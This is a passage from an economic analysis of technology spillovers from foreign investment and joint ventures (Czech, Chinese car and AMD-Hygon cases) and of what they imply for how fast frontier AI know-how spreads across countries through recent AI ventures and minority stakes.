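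The choice of method can matter more than the data. In *Foreign Investment and Domestic Productivity in the Czech Republic*, Hampl and Havránek (2018) pooled 332 estimates from eight studies and found an average effect of zero. With best-practice methods, they estimated that a 10-percentage-point increase in foreign presence raised domestic productivity by 11 percent, or by 19 percent for joint ventures. But the estimated gain grew by 1.35 percentage points with each year of newer data, and they extended this trend to 2018 although the last of the eight studies came out in 2013. Eight years of that trend would add up to the whole 11 percent.

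### What makes spillovers larger

**Shared ownership** has the most consistent support. In Javorcik's data, each additional point of foreign presence among customers was associated with a 4 percent gain for domestic suppliers when the customers had both foreign and local owners. When the customers were fully foreign-owned, the gain was 0.9 percent and not significant. The difference between the two gains was significant in three of her four tests. She found no difference between projects with minority and majority foreign ownership.

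Havranek and Irsova also find smaller spillovers from fully foreign-owned projects. For a 10-percentage-point increase in foreign presence, the gain is about 2 percentage points lower for suppliers and 1.4 points lower for competitors.

Javorcik's explanation is that joint ventures buy more of their inputs locally. In a survey she cites from neighboring Latvia, over half of the partly foreign-owned companies bought inputs locally, compared with 9 percent of the fully foreign-owned ones. If that is the whole explanation, a joint venture that buys little from local firms should not spread more technology than a wholly owned subsidiary. The effect on competitors suggests that technology also spreads in another way, since competitors may find it easier to access the technology of a company with a local partner.

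**A modest technology gap** between investors and local firms also helps technology spread. Local firms have more to learn from a much more advanced investor, but they often cannot make parts to the standard it needs and struggle to copy what it does. For competitors, the size of the gap was the most important of the nine influences that Havranek and Irsova tested. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap lowers the effect of 10 points of foreign presence by 1.6 percentage points. If a country moved toward joint ventures with investors that have a somewhat smaller lead, the average effect on competitors could rise from zero to 3 percent.

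Their estimates for Mexico vary widely with the investor's origin. Under best-practice assumptions, a 10-percentage-point increase in American presence raises suppliers' productivity by 9 percent, compared with 16 percent for German presence and 21 percent for South Korean presence. Distance explains most of the difference between the American and German figures, because investors from far away buy more inputs locally. South Korea's smaller technology gap with Mexico explains the difference between the German and South Korean figures.

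Havranek and Irsova measure the technology gap by comparing income per person in the two countries, which is a very rough stand-in for the gap between two firms.

**Absorptive capacity** is the usual explanation for the gap result. Urata and Baek tested it directly with World Bank surveys of firms in 107 countries from 2007 to 2020. Their regression includes a term that multiplies foreign presence by a measure of absorptive capacity. A positive coefficient on that term means foreign presence helps capable firms more than others. The firm measures include formal staff training, a recognized quality certificate and a license for foreign technology. The country measures include college enrollment and openness to trade.

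On average, firms in these developing countries gained from foreign customers and foreign suppliers but not from foreign competitors. Firms with higher absorptive capacity gained through all three channels. This last result is plausible but weaker than it looks, because the equation controls for differences between industries, countries and years but not for all differences between firms. A well-run firm is likely to have a training program, a certificate and rising productivity whether or not foreign firms are nearby.

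Researchers also disagree about whether foreign investment helps only countries whose schools, banks and institutions are good enough. Many argue that it does. Bruno and colleagues find that the benefits depend much less on these conditions, and that they are larger in countries below the supposed thresholds. The evidence that education matters is somewhat stronger for spillovers to competing firms, which Havranek and Irsova find are larger in countries with more college students.

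### From factories to AI companies

Nobody has run this regression for AI developers, and it would be of little use because there are too few of them. The data for Lithuania alone covered about 2,000 manufacturing firms a year, while most countries have no more than a handful of companies that train large models. Evidence from factories can give at most an order-of-magnitude estimate for AI, and only after converting productivity to months.

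We can roughly convert a productivity gain into months using the pace of algorithmic progress. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, a lab that gets x percent more from the same compute has moved ahead by 8 × log₂(1 + x/100) months. For a gain of 11 percent, that is 8 × 0.15, or 1.2 months.

| Who gains | Gain for 10 points of foreign presence | Equivalent time | Source |
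|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers, corrected average | 3% | 10 days | Havranek and Irsova |
| Suppliers, best practice | 11% | 5 weeks | Havranek and Irsova |
| Czech firms, joint ventures, best practice | 19% | 2 months | Hampl and Havránek |
| Buyers | 0.7% | 2 days | Havranek and Irsova |
| Competitors, all countries | 0% | None | Havranek and Irsova |
| Competitors, Britain | 0.5% | 2 days | Haskel and colleagues |

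The conversion treats a factory's productivity like a lab's efficiency with compute, but a factory can become more productive by reducing defects or holding less stock, and neither has a close equivalent in training a model. Still, the measured lag between followers and the frontier varies by two or three months depending on the method, and every entry in the table except the joint-venture figure is smaller than that.

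The supplier figures are the largest and the hardest to apply to AI. A foreign AI company buys chips, data-center space, electricity and human-written training data, and most of its suppliers could become much better at their work without helping anyone train a stronger model. The nearest match to the Czech casting firm would be a local data company. If a foreign lab taught it how to write and check difficult training examples, it could sell the same service to a domestic lab the next month. An analyst who finds such a supplier has a reason to use the 3 percent figure. Otherwise, the starting value for this channel should be zero.

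The factory evidence probably understates how much technology spreads to buyers of AI. A firm that buys better steel makes a better product but learns little about making steel. An AI customer can train its own model on the outputs of the model it pays for, a method called distillation, and become a competitor, which rarely happens in manufacturing. The contract's rules on the use of outputs matter more here than the 0.7 percent figure.

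The effect on competitors is the hardest to estimate. The zero is a net figure, in which lost sales may cancel out learning. A government worried about the spread of frontier capability cares about the learning, and a domestic lab that loses customers to a foreign one still knows its methods, though it may have less money for compute. Leading AI labs are also closer to British and American manufacturers than to Venezuelan ones in the skill of their staff, and the technology gap is modest if a lag of four to ten months is the right comparison. These are reasons to choose a value above zero, but labs guard their methods closely, and competitors already learn from published papers and downloadable models without any foreign investor nearby. The British figure of 0.5 percent is a reasonable starting value, though a single well-placed recruit could bring enough knowledge to make it irrelevant.

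The estimates also come from much smaller changes in foreign presence than the purchase of an AI lab could cause. In Lithuania, foreign presence among customers averaged 8 percent across industries in 2000, and the highest value was 17 percent. If a foreign company buys the only large AI lab in a small country, foreign presence in that industry goes from zero to 100 percent in a day. Multiplying the estimated effect of a 10-point increase by ten would be unreliable because no one has data on changes of that size. The purchase also leaves no domestic competitor to receive a spillover.

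Joint ventures spread more technology partly because they buy more from local suppliers, and most AI ventures would buy little locally. A local partner might still pass on what it learns, and studies of Chinese joint ventures are better evidence for that because they look at the partners themselves. The effect of distance does not apply to AI, because sending software to another continent costs almost nothing.

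For the spillover list, a sensible range is zero to five weeks for each 10 points of foreign presence, with a central value of a few days. An estimate above five weeks makes sense only for a specific route, such as a named team that is likely to leave for a domestic lab, and that route needs its own estimate.

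## How long transferred technology takes to arrive and to leak

A deal saves a follower time only if the technology is still ahead of the alternatives when the follower puts it to use. That depends on how old the technology is when its owner sends it abroad, how long the follower takes to master it, and how soon rivals get it anyway. If a follower is seven months behind, a method that was three months old at signing and takes two months to master saves at most two months. Studies of older industries have mostly found that these delays last years.

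### Age at transfer

Multinational companies usually send older technology to subsidiaries in developing countries than to those in rich ones. Mansfield and Romeo (1980), in *Technology Transfer to Overseas Subsidiaries by U.S.-Based Firms*, attributed this to many new technologies being unsuited to developing countries or too expensive to move there. Other economists suspect that owners hold back their best technology because local competitors might copy it.

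In *Multinationals, technology transfers and spillovers*, Wan (2020) tests that suspicion with a model. A multinational chooses which of its technologies to send to its subsidiary, which then makes each unit at cost c. A local competitor copies the technology imperfectly and makes each unit at cost c/λ, where λ is the spillover rate, between 0 and 1. Both firms then decide how much to produce. If demand is linear and the transfer costs nothing, easier copying makes the multinational more willing to send its newest technology, which it does only when λ is above one half.

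In Wan's example, new technology cuts the subsidiary's labor from 20 hours a unit to 10. At a spillover rate of 80 percent, the competitor's labor falls from 25 hours to 12.5. At 40 percent, it falls from 50 hours to 25. The subsidiary saves 10 hours either way, but the competitor saves twice as many hours at the lower spillover rate, where it copies less well.

The threshold rises to n/(n+1) with n identical local competitors, so with three of them the owner sends its newest technology only if λ exceeds 0.75. With M multinationals and one local firm, it falls to 1/(M+1), or 0.25 for three multinationals, because a company that holds back loses ground to the others. In the model, the local firm's own technology is so poor that it copies whatever arrives, which is not true of a lab a few months behind the frontier. The effect of competition among multinationals is more likely to carry over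 to AI, so a government that negotiates with three American labs can probably get newer models than one that negotiates with only one.

Ownership also affects which technology a company sends abroad. *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (Kogut and Zander, 2003) examines 82 cases in which companies transferred to other countries the ability to manufacture 35 major Swedish innovations. The harder a technology was to write down or teach, the more likely the company was to send it to a wholly owned subsidiary rather than to another firm. Older technologies are often better documented, which makes them easier to license. A licensee or outside partner can therefore expect older technology than a subsidiary gets.

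An AI contract can avoid this delay by licensing each new model on its release date, which keeps the age of the transferred technology near zero for years.

### Mastery time

Economists have measured the cost of mastering a technology more often than the time it takes. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, estimated the cost to companies of moving manufacturing know-how between countries. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, reports that across 26 projects these costs ranged from 2 to 59 percent of total project costs and averaged 19 percent, which would be $19 million for a $100 million plant. They cover know-how about organization, quality control and manufacturing procedures, but not the machines, blueprints and technical specifications that the recipient gets.

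Transfer costs fell with each repeat transfer of the same technology and with the recipient's experience. Kogut and Zander attribute these costs to writing down and teaching complex knowledge, which takes more effort when the recipient is less capable. A company that has done this once already has manuals and knows where recipients get stuck. Companies can also pay to speed up a transfer somewhat. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, Teece (2008) studied 20 international projects to set up plants using American technology and found that faster completion cost more.

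Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it fully, is the hardest know-how to transfer. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, whom von Hippel quotes, observed that skilled people follow rules they don't know they are following. For example, swimmers stay afloat partly because they never quite empty their lungs, but few could explain this to a beginner. Since nobody can write such a skill down, learners have to pick it up by example, as apprentices do.

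Von Hippel also cites a scientist's account of why gravitational wave detectors are hard to copy. The way the original builder glued the sensors might be critical, and the builder might forget to mention that the technician always puts a copy of the journal *Physical Review* on top of them as a weight. The builder could explain this in one sentence but doesn't realize the other team needs to know it.

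Tacit knowledge therefore spreads only as fast as experts can travel and teach. An expert can teach only a few colleagues at a time and has to be where the problem is. When companies transferred aircraft technology to Japan, they exchanged engineers and workers, according to a study that Kogut and Zander cite. Tyre and von Hippel followed the diagnosis of 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards. The work moved between the development lab and the plant, two to three hours apart by car, about twice per failure on average and up to seven times. Each piece of information was easy to send, but the engineers could not tell which piece they needed until they had tried something.

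Training a large model probably involves the same kind of trial and error. A lab can send all its training code in minutes, but the recipient may not learn why a setting has a certain value, or which data source ruined one of the lab's earlier runs, until its own run fails.

### Leak time

Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms on how soon their rivals learned what they were doing. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned how the finished product or process worked within about a year.

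These figures measure when rivals have the information. Rivals still have to build something with it, and studies that measure visible results find longer delays. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to track ideas between American firms. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These lags include the time rivals spend mastering an idea, because they cite it only after they have learned it, worked on it and written up their own results. *The Transfer of Knowledge across Countries* reports that foreign investment raises the productivity of American firms within two years, mainly in high-tech industries.

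Much of the leakage happens without an investor. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers who need unpublished know-how and often have reason to ask colleagues at competing firms, who are most likely to have it. The baseline for leakage without investment should include such conversations.

Borders slow the spread of knowledge less than they used to. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the time until a patent's first citation from abroad has halved in 50 years. Foreign citations took 12 percent longer than domestic ones in 1988, but the difference had essentially disappeared by 2020.

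Countries still differ widely in how soon they can build on an invention. WIPO estimates that inventors in the United States take three years to build on an Indian breakthrough, while inventors in India take 11 to build on an American one. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity. In the same data, China appears to reuse less than 5 percent of American breakthroughs within five years, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese AI models trailing American ones by months. Patents probably don't record most of what AI labs learn from each other.

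### Adoption delays between countries

Other economists measure how long a new technology takes to first reach a country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

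Records of a technology's first use are patchy, so they infer the arrival date from the shape of later growth. In simplified form:

y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D) + ε

Here y is the logarithm of a country's output from the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and ε is random error. The logarithm on the right rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens. If a country's curve is still steep 60 years after the invention, the technology probably arrived late. Only 57 percent of the country-technology pairs gave plausible and precise estimates.

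The average lag is 51 years for the telegraph, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Fink and colleagues summarize the trend as a fall from a 50-year lag before 1950 to a 15-year lag after 2000. The 15-year figure is puzzling, because the only two of their technologies that date from after 2000 have lags of 7 and 2 years. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that countries have converged three times faster in their use of technologies developed since 1925 than in their use of older ones.

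Some recent technologies spread slowly. The average lag is 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars, partly because it is measured from a laboratory cell in 1954 and a prototype in 1973, long before either product was competitive. Mobile networks and the internet could also build on equipment that countries already had. Generative AI had an even better start, and WIPO notes that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release.

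These lags describe the use of a technology, though, and a country can use computers without knowing how to make them. The lags are a guide to how fast model weights or access to a running model can spread, but a poor one for training know-how, where the studies of mastery and leaks are more relevant.

### Years of delay and a lag of months

| Delay | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Invention to use in another country, 31 technologies | 41 years on average | Fink and colleagues |
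| Same, internet | 6 years | Fink and colleagues |
| Technology cited by another firm | 4.8 years | *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* |
| Foreign investment to higher productivity in American firms | Up to 2 years | *The Transfer of Knowledge across Countries* |
| Development decision to rivals' knowledge of it | 12 to 18 months | Mansfield |
| New product or process to rivals' knowledge of its details | About 1 year | Mansfield |
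| American to Chinese AI models | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |

Every delay reported in the older literature is longer than the AI lag. If know-how from an investment took as long to master, the frontier would have moved on by the time the recipient could use it. By contrast, a recipient with enough chips could use model weights within days. Suppose a deal transfers methods that halve the compute needed for a given performance, which equals eight months of progress at the recent pace. If the recipient needs six months to make the methods work, it has two months of advantage left, but if it needs nine, they will be out of date before they work.

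This arithmetic assumes that later discoveries replace the methods. If later discoveries build on the methods instead, the recipient keeps the twofold advantage in its next model and the one after that. A trick for tuning one kind of model probably goes out of date quickly, but the skill of keeping thousands of chips running through a three-month training run probably lasts, and the recipient has to learn it only once. If mastering such a skill takes a year, the gain arrives later but lasts, so an estimate that stops at the next model will be too low.

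The delays measured for factories may also be too long for a capable AI lab. Teece found lower costs for experienced recipients, and Wan notes that costs were almost negligible in industries such as chemicals, where equipment and blueprints carry most of the information. Training code is more like a blueprint than a craft. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, without any deal. DeepSeek may have started its own work earlier and so needed more than four months, but the short gap makes it implausible that a lab of that quality would need several years to master the technology. A company that has never trained a large model is more like a first-time recipient in Teece's study, and nobody has measured how long such a company needs.

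Information about plans is the clearest exception, because a recipient has little to master before using it. A competent lab that learns which research direction a leader has chosen, and that early results are good, can reassign its staff and chips the same week. The firms Mansfield studied kept such decisions from rivals for 12 to 18 months. An investor with a board seat may hear of them at once, which gives it a head start until the rest of the industry finds out. OpenAI must have known o3's results more than four months before releasing it. Given a lag of seven months, a head start of that length could be worth more than the training code.

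An analyst can assume that a recipient with the chips will master transferred weights in a few days. For documented methods, a reasonable guess is two to four months for a lab already training large models and at least a year for a newcomer. If the contract covers files but no engineers, the longer figure is safer.

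## Joint ventures and technology handed over for market access

Companies that send technology abroad usually choose how new it is and how much help to provide with it. Some governments try to limit that choice by letting foreign companies sell in the country only through a joint venture with a local partner, and expecting them to bring technology into the venture. Economists call this bargain quid pro quo. India, Mexico, Turkey, Nigeria and Malaysia have all required joint ventures, according to *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018). Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from China, and the most detailed evidence is about cars.

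### How the bargain works

General Motors (GM) introduced China to the idea of joint ventures. In October 1978 its chief executive, Thomas Murphy, suggested one to Chinese officials, who were unfamiliar with the concept and passed it on to the country's leader, Deng Xiaoping. GM's board then vetoed the investment, and the company did not enter China until 1997, according to the appendix to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025).

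For more than a decade, exchanging market access for technology brought China very little technology. American Motors and Volkswagen set up the first two car ventures there in 1983 and 1984. The early ventures mostly assembled imported kits of parts for outdated models, because kits avoided an import tax of 180 to 220 percent on finished cars. The foreign partners earned money on the kits and had little reason to share their knowledge. In 1994 the government banned kit assembly, capped the foreign share at 50 percent, required the ventures to set up research centers and rewarded the use of local parts. Foreign shares rose under these rules, from between 30 and 50 percent to almost always 50, but the government tightened its control over the work done inside the ventures.

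Companies accept the bargain because the market is large and the technology they give up is supposed to stay in it. Prescott (2015), in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo*, notes that GM sold over 3 million vehicles in China in 2014, about twice as many as in Europe. GM's partner, SAIC, shares the right to make certain models in China but cannot sell them in the United States. Similarly, when a Chinese firm and a foreign partner jointly own a Chinese patent, the patent either has no counterpart abroad or has one that virtually always leaves out the Chinese firm's name.

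This barrier would be much weaker for AI. A car maker that wants to sell a copied model in the United States needs a factory and dealers, and has to deal with patent claims. An AI lab that has learned better training methods from a joint venture can use them in its next model and publish the weights worldwide, and nobody could easily tell which methods came from the foreign partner. A contract can forbid this, but the partner would have to prove a breach.

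### What Chinese car makers learned

Bai and colleagues measured how much the Chinese partners learned, using quality surveys of recent car buyers that the market research firm J.D. Power ran every year from 2001 to 2014. In 2014 the firm questioned 18,884 owners, about 110 for each model. One survey counts the problems owners noticed in their first 90 days, in nine areas such as the engine and the interior. The other records owners' satisfaction with ten aspects of the car, including fuel economy.

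Bai and colleagues tested whether Chinese carmakers had learned from their foreign partners by checking whether their own cars shared the particular strengths of the cars made by their joint ventures. BMW's venture with the Chinese company Brilliance makes cars with strong engines, and Toyota's venture with First Auto Works makes fuel-efficient ones. If Brilliance's own cars have unusually good engines for their overall quality, and First Auto Works' own cars are unusually fuel-efficient, the two companies have probably learned from their partners. Comparing companies with and without a foreign partner would have been misleading, because every Chinese company with a partner was state-owned and launched its own brands only after its venture had begun, so there is no earlier quality to compare.

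Their calculation first separates what a car is especially good at from how good it is overall:

score = the model's overall quality that year + the average for that dimension, type of car and year + relative strength

It then pairs every Chinese-brand model with every joint-venture model sold in the same year and estimates, in simplified form:

domestic strength = α + β₀ × venture strength + β₁ × (venture strength × A) + ε

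The variable A is 1 if the domestic company co-owns the venture and 0 if it doesn't, so β₁ measures how much more a company's own cars resemble those of its venture than those of other ventures. For cars of the same type, β₁ is 0.098. If the venture's car is one standard deviation better on engines, its partner's own car is about a tenth of a standard deviation better than other Chinese companies' cars. The coefficient for two models from the same venture is 0.584, about six times as large.

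The often-cited figure of 8.3 percent comes from applying this coefficient to defects. Cars made by the ventures averaged 179 defects per 100 vehicles over the period, while the partners' own cars had 498 in 2001, a gap of 319. Multiplying that gap by the coefficient, 0.098, gives about 31 defects, which is 8.3 percent of the 375-defect reduction in the partners' cars by 2014.

That calculation assumes a company closes the same share of the gap in overall quality as in particular strengths. It also counts only the advantage that Chinese companies with foreign partners had over those without. The companies without partners also improved, from 348 defects in 2001–2003 to 133 in 2014, and foreign car makers may have helped by training workers and raising standards among shared suppliers. The 8.3 percent is therefore the contribution of the ownership tie, and a low estimate of foreign investment's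 effect on the quality of Chinese cars.

The resemblance could have other causes, and Bai and colleagues tested several. Chinese companies might have picked partners with strengths like their own, but the resemblance appears only in ventures formed before 2000, when most domestic companies could barely make a passenger car. Politics and chance decided some of those partnerships. A Chinese minister who went to Germany in 1978 to court Daimler-Benz noticed that most cars on the street were Volkswagens and went to Volkswagen instead. Companies might also have copied their partners' strengths to profit from the partners' image. In a consumer survey, 74 percent of people knew that BMW and Brilliance were partners and 7 percent knew that Peugeot Citroën and Changan were, but companies with better-known partnerships did not resemble their partners more closely.

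The learning was slow. The resemblance is clearest in ventures more than ten years old, and there is no sign of it in those younger than five. A delay that long would make a joint venture useless for catching up in AI, but much of it probably came from lack of interest. The state-owned partners focused on sales targets, and the government did not announce its goal of building up Chinese brands until 2004. SAIC launched its first brand in 2006. An AI lab that is already training its own models would use what it learned in its next training run.

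### Workers, suppliers and the missing patents

Almost none of this learning came through licenses. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licenses in the Chinese car industry between 2001 and 2019, only 27 came from a joint venture.

Worker moves account for roughly 34 percent of the partners' extra learning, and shared suppliers account for another 14 percent. Bai and colleagues collected the job histories of 52,898 LinkedIn users in the industry and found 617 who had moved from a joint venture to a domestic company. About 27 percent of them went to the venture's own Chinese partner, compared with the 9 percent expected by chance. A partner's model and its venture's model had 12 parts suppliers in common on average, against 5.4 for unrelated pairs. The 34 and 14 percent figures are correlations, and LinkedIn covers only some of the workforce.

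That leaves about half of the learning unexplained. The effect grew with the number of cars the venture had built but not with the partner's own output, which suggests Chinese managers and engineers learned a good deal from watching the venture work. The equivalent in AI would be a local engineer who sits in on training runs and sees why the team abandons one and restarts another.

Rules against poaching and limits on who may work in the venture would therefore address more of the risk than patent clauses would. Contracts cannot cover all of it, because workers also carried knowledge, though less of it, to Chinese companies that had no stake in the venture.

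### Productivity gains and weaker incentives

The car industry may not be typical, since state-owned car makers may be unusually slow to learn. Jiang and colleagues studied joint ventures across Chinese manufacturing from 1998 to 2007. Foreign investors tended to choose large, productive and innovative partners whose productivity was already rising, so simply comparing firms with and without ventures would have overstated the ventures' effect. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared each firm with itself before and after its venture, and with firms that never had one. They found no difference in trend beforehand. Afterwards, the partners' productivity rose by 7 percent in the main estimate and by 15 percent with a method that allows for ventures starting in different years. Their patent applications rose by about 5 percent.

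A productivity gain of 7 to 15 percent equals three and a half to seven weeks of algorithmic progress at the conversion rate used earlier. The gain went mainly to young, small, private firms and disappeared for state-owned ones. This seems to conflict with the car study, where all the firms that learned were state-owned, but a company can improve its engines without becoming more productive. Gains were also largest when the investor came from a country at the technological frontier, such as the United States or Britain.

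Jiang and colleagues also found gains for other Chinese firms in the same industry, which most studies of competitors did not. This may be because they measured the presence of joint ventures, while most studies count all foreign companies. Earlier evidence suggests that companies with shared ownership spread more technology. The gains grew after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 and dropped many of its joint-venture requirements. Perhaps investors brought better technology because they trusted the rules more. If so, a government that wants foreign technology may get more of it by relaxing its requirements for investors.

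Joint ventures can also reduce the domestic partner's need to develop its own technology, because it already profits from selling the foreign partner's designs. Sabrina Howell's 2018 paper on joint ventures and technology adoption examined China's 2009 fuel economy standards, which forced car makers to either adopt better technology or sell smaller, less powerful cars. Chinese companies mostly chose less powerful, cheaper cars, and those with foreign partners cut quality more than those without.

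*The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) models competition between American and Chinese firms. In the model, leading Chinese firms do less research of their own when they have a joint venture, because technology reaches them anyway. They do more if the United States bans the ventures, but China's productivity growth is still much slower under the ban, so the extra research replaces only part of what the ventures supplied. An estimate of an AI deal's effect should likewise subtract the research the lab would have done without the deal. If a lab cancels a project because it expects to get the method from its partner, the deal saves it only the time between getting the method and when it would have finished the project itself.

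The largest estimate of what the bargain brought China comes from Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott's *Quid Pro Quo* (2015). Their model of the world economy implies that by 2010 Chinese firms had obtained more than half of the technology they owned from foreign firms. They inferred this by working out how much technology China must have been demanding to produce the actual flows of foreign investment. The figure counts technology that firms own, and a Chinese company that owns half the rights to a GM design may still be unable to design the next car. The model also suggests that the policy reduced the stock of knowledge in advanced countries by about 5 percent, because companies invest less in inventing when they expect to give away part of an invention.

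### Forced or agreed

The United States treats trading technology for market access as coercion. In 2018 the US Trade Representative reported on an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unfair foreign practices. The agency said that key parts of China's system for obtaining technology were ownership caps, joint-venture requirements, and official approvals that companies could not get without disclosing their technology. It acknowledged that Chinese law might not state the demand, which it called "often an unwritten rule for market access." The Trump administration cited these practices when it put tariffs on $50 billion worth of Chinese goods.

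Surveys suggest that some companies, but not all, were pressured to transfer technology. In a 2018 report by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 21 percent of 434 companies said they had faced such pressure. It fell most heavily on industries that the government considered important, with 44 percent of companies reporting it in aerospace and 41 percent in chemicals. Companies may underreport the pressure because, according to Prescott, the negotiations are secret and companies must stay silent about the terms to gain market access.

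China has since changed its written rules. WTO membership already barred it from openly demanding technology in return for market access. Its Foreign Investment Law, passed in March 2019 and in force since January 2020, forbids officials to use administrative means to force technology transfer and leaves the terms of technical cooperation to the companies. In 2022 the government also lifted the cap on foreign ownership of car makers. But a local partner can still ask for technology, and a foreign company that needs the partner for things such as licenses or government customers may agree.

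Choi and colleagues take the opposing view, stressing that American firms formed ventures voluntarily and knowingly accepted the risk of leaks to gain customers and cheap labor. In their model, firms that form ventures earn more over time than they would without them, even after their partners catch up.

A company may agree to a joint venture that harms its country, because it weighs the loss of its own future sales but ignores the sales that its rivals at home will lose. Choi and colleagues quote a former Tesla executive who said that one American company wins in this game, while all the Chinese companies do. They also found that American firms did worse in sales, employment and innovation in industries with more foreign investment into China. Their model suggests that banning joint ventures from 1999 would have raised American welfare by 1.2 percent and real wages by 2.9 percent, while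 cutting the leading companies' profits by 22 percent and China's welfare by 10.3 percent.

In the same model, a ban starting in 2025 makes the United States worse off, because by then the technology gap is small and there is less technology left to leak. A ban also makes the country worse off in a version where companies that form ventures have to compensate their domestic rivals, because far fewer ventures form and those that do benefit the country. Both results depend on how the model treats small competitors, and the model was not designed with AI in mind. But they imply that a government reviewing an AI venture should ask about the loss to other domestic labs, which the company applying for approval has no reason to mention.

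In October 2025 China itself objected to forced technology transfer, after reports that the European Union was considering rules that would make Chinese companies share technology when they build battery or car factories in Europe. In 2015 Prescott had expected China to care more about protecting technology as it acquired more of its own. He also thought the United States would gain almost nothing by imposing such terms on China, because China had so little advanced technology to take. China now has advanced technology in batteries and open-weight AI models, though anyone can download the models without such a deal.

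### AMD's processor venture

The closest precedent for a joint venture in advanced computing is the one that the American chip designer AMD formed in China in 2016. AMD makes processors that run x86, the instruction set of most servers and personal computers, which very few companies have the right to use. AMD was short of money, and its partner THATIC, an investment company in Tianjin, agreed to pay $293 million in license fees, plus royalties, for the technology to design server chips for the Chinese market.

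The partners split the business into two companies. AMD owned 51 percent of the company that held the licensed technology, which gave it control of the license. Its Chinese partner, THATIC, owned 70 percent of Hygon, which designed and sold the chips.

Hygon's first processor, the Dhyana, went into production in 2018, a little over two years after the deal and about a year after AMD's first server chip of the same generation. The two designs were nearly identical, and Hygon's main visible change was support for Chinese encryption standards. Hygon was a newcomer, and it needed two years even with a finished design and AMD's help. Producing a chip takes longer than loading a file of model weights, but the case gives some reason to doubt claims that an inexperienced licensee will match the licensor within months.

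In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hygon, its sister company and THATIC on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying listed firms without a license. AMD had already said it would not license its newer designs to the venture. The listing ended AMD's technical support and made AMD very unlikely to change its mind. AMD defended the deal by saying that it had briefed the Commerce and Defense Departments starting in 2015 and that they had raised no objection.

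The controls could not take back the technology Hygon already had. It kept selling x86 processors, developed further versions from the licensed design, and listed its shares in Shanghai in 2022. Meanwhile, AMD released several new generations of processors. The one-generation license gave Hygon a usable product and a design its engineers could build on, but how far it trailed AMD depended on how well it could develop that design alone. There is no public figure for how many years the license saved Hygon.

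A license for a single AI model would work in a similar way. The weights would be out of date within months, and later export controls would cut off updates. The recipient's engineers would keep whatever they had learned about the design by adapting the model.

### The AI ventures of 2025 and 2026

Judging by their announced terms, the best-known recent AI ventures transfer much less technology than AMD's did. Their contracts are not public, so they may include transfers that the companies did not announce.

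**Japan.** In February 2025 OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced an equally owned venture, SB OAI Japan, to sell AI systems to large Japanese companies. SoftBank also committed to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for use in its own group. The venture lets customers use OpenAI's models and trains local staff to connect them to a customer's data and software. The partners announced no transfer of weights or training methods. The arrangement is valuable to Japanese companies, but it brings Japan no closer to making a frontier model unless someone there trains a model on the outputs.

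**India.** Reliance Industries and Meta announced a venture in August 2025, owned 70 percent by Reliance and 30 percent by Meta, with about $100 million in initial funding. It was to build business software on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Any Indian company could already download Llama's weights, so the venture adds whatever Meta's engineers teach Reliance's about adapting models. It probably has almost no effect on India's lag behind the frontier, but it may have a much larger effect on how many Indian companies use AI.

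In November 2025, Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a joint venture with AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco to build up to one gigawatt of data centers by 2030. The venture gives Humain compute and experience running large clusters of chips. Neither AMD nor Cisco develops frontier models, so they had no frontier weights to share.

When an American lab rents a data center abroad to serve local customers, it stores copies of its model's weights on the chips there. The local owner of the building has no right to the weights, and stealing them would break the contract, but protecting them depends on security as well as law. These copies therefore belong in the theft scenario rather than among the things the venture transfers.

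**The United States.** A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of the American business of its video app, TikTok, or lose the market. The stated purpose was national security, but the condition resembled China's old rule for foreign car makers, which could operate there only through ventures that local owners controlled. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the resulting American venture, which was completed in January 2026. The American companies Oracle and Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX took 15 percent each, and other investors hold the rest.

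The technology was the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees and is not a frontier model. ByteDance kept ownership of it and licensed it to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. Oracle also reviews the source code there. Of these four ventures, only this one's announced terms gave the recipient a company's proprietary code. China had put such algorithms on its export control list in 2020, so Beijing had a say in whether the license went ahead. The American engineers who retrain the algorithm will learn how it behaves, the same kind of learning by observation that Bai and colleagues inferred in the car ventures.

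## Foreign minority stakes in frontier AI companies

In the AI joint ventures announced so far, the local partner mostly got a product to sell or data centers to run. An investor that buys shares in a frontier company gets closer to the people who build the models. State-backed investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia now hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. Depending on the contract, a minority stake may bring only a financial return, or it may include a working copy of every model the company releases.

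### What corporate investors learned from American start-ups

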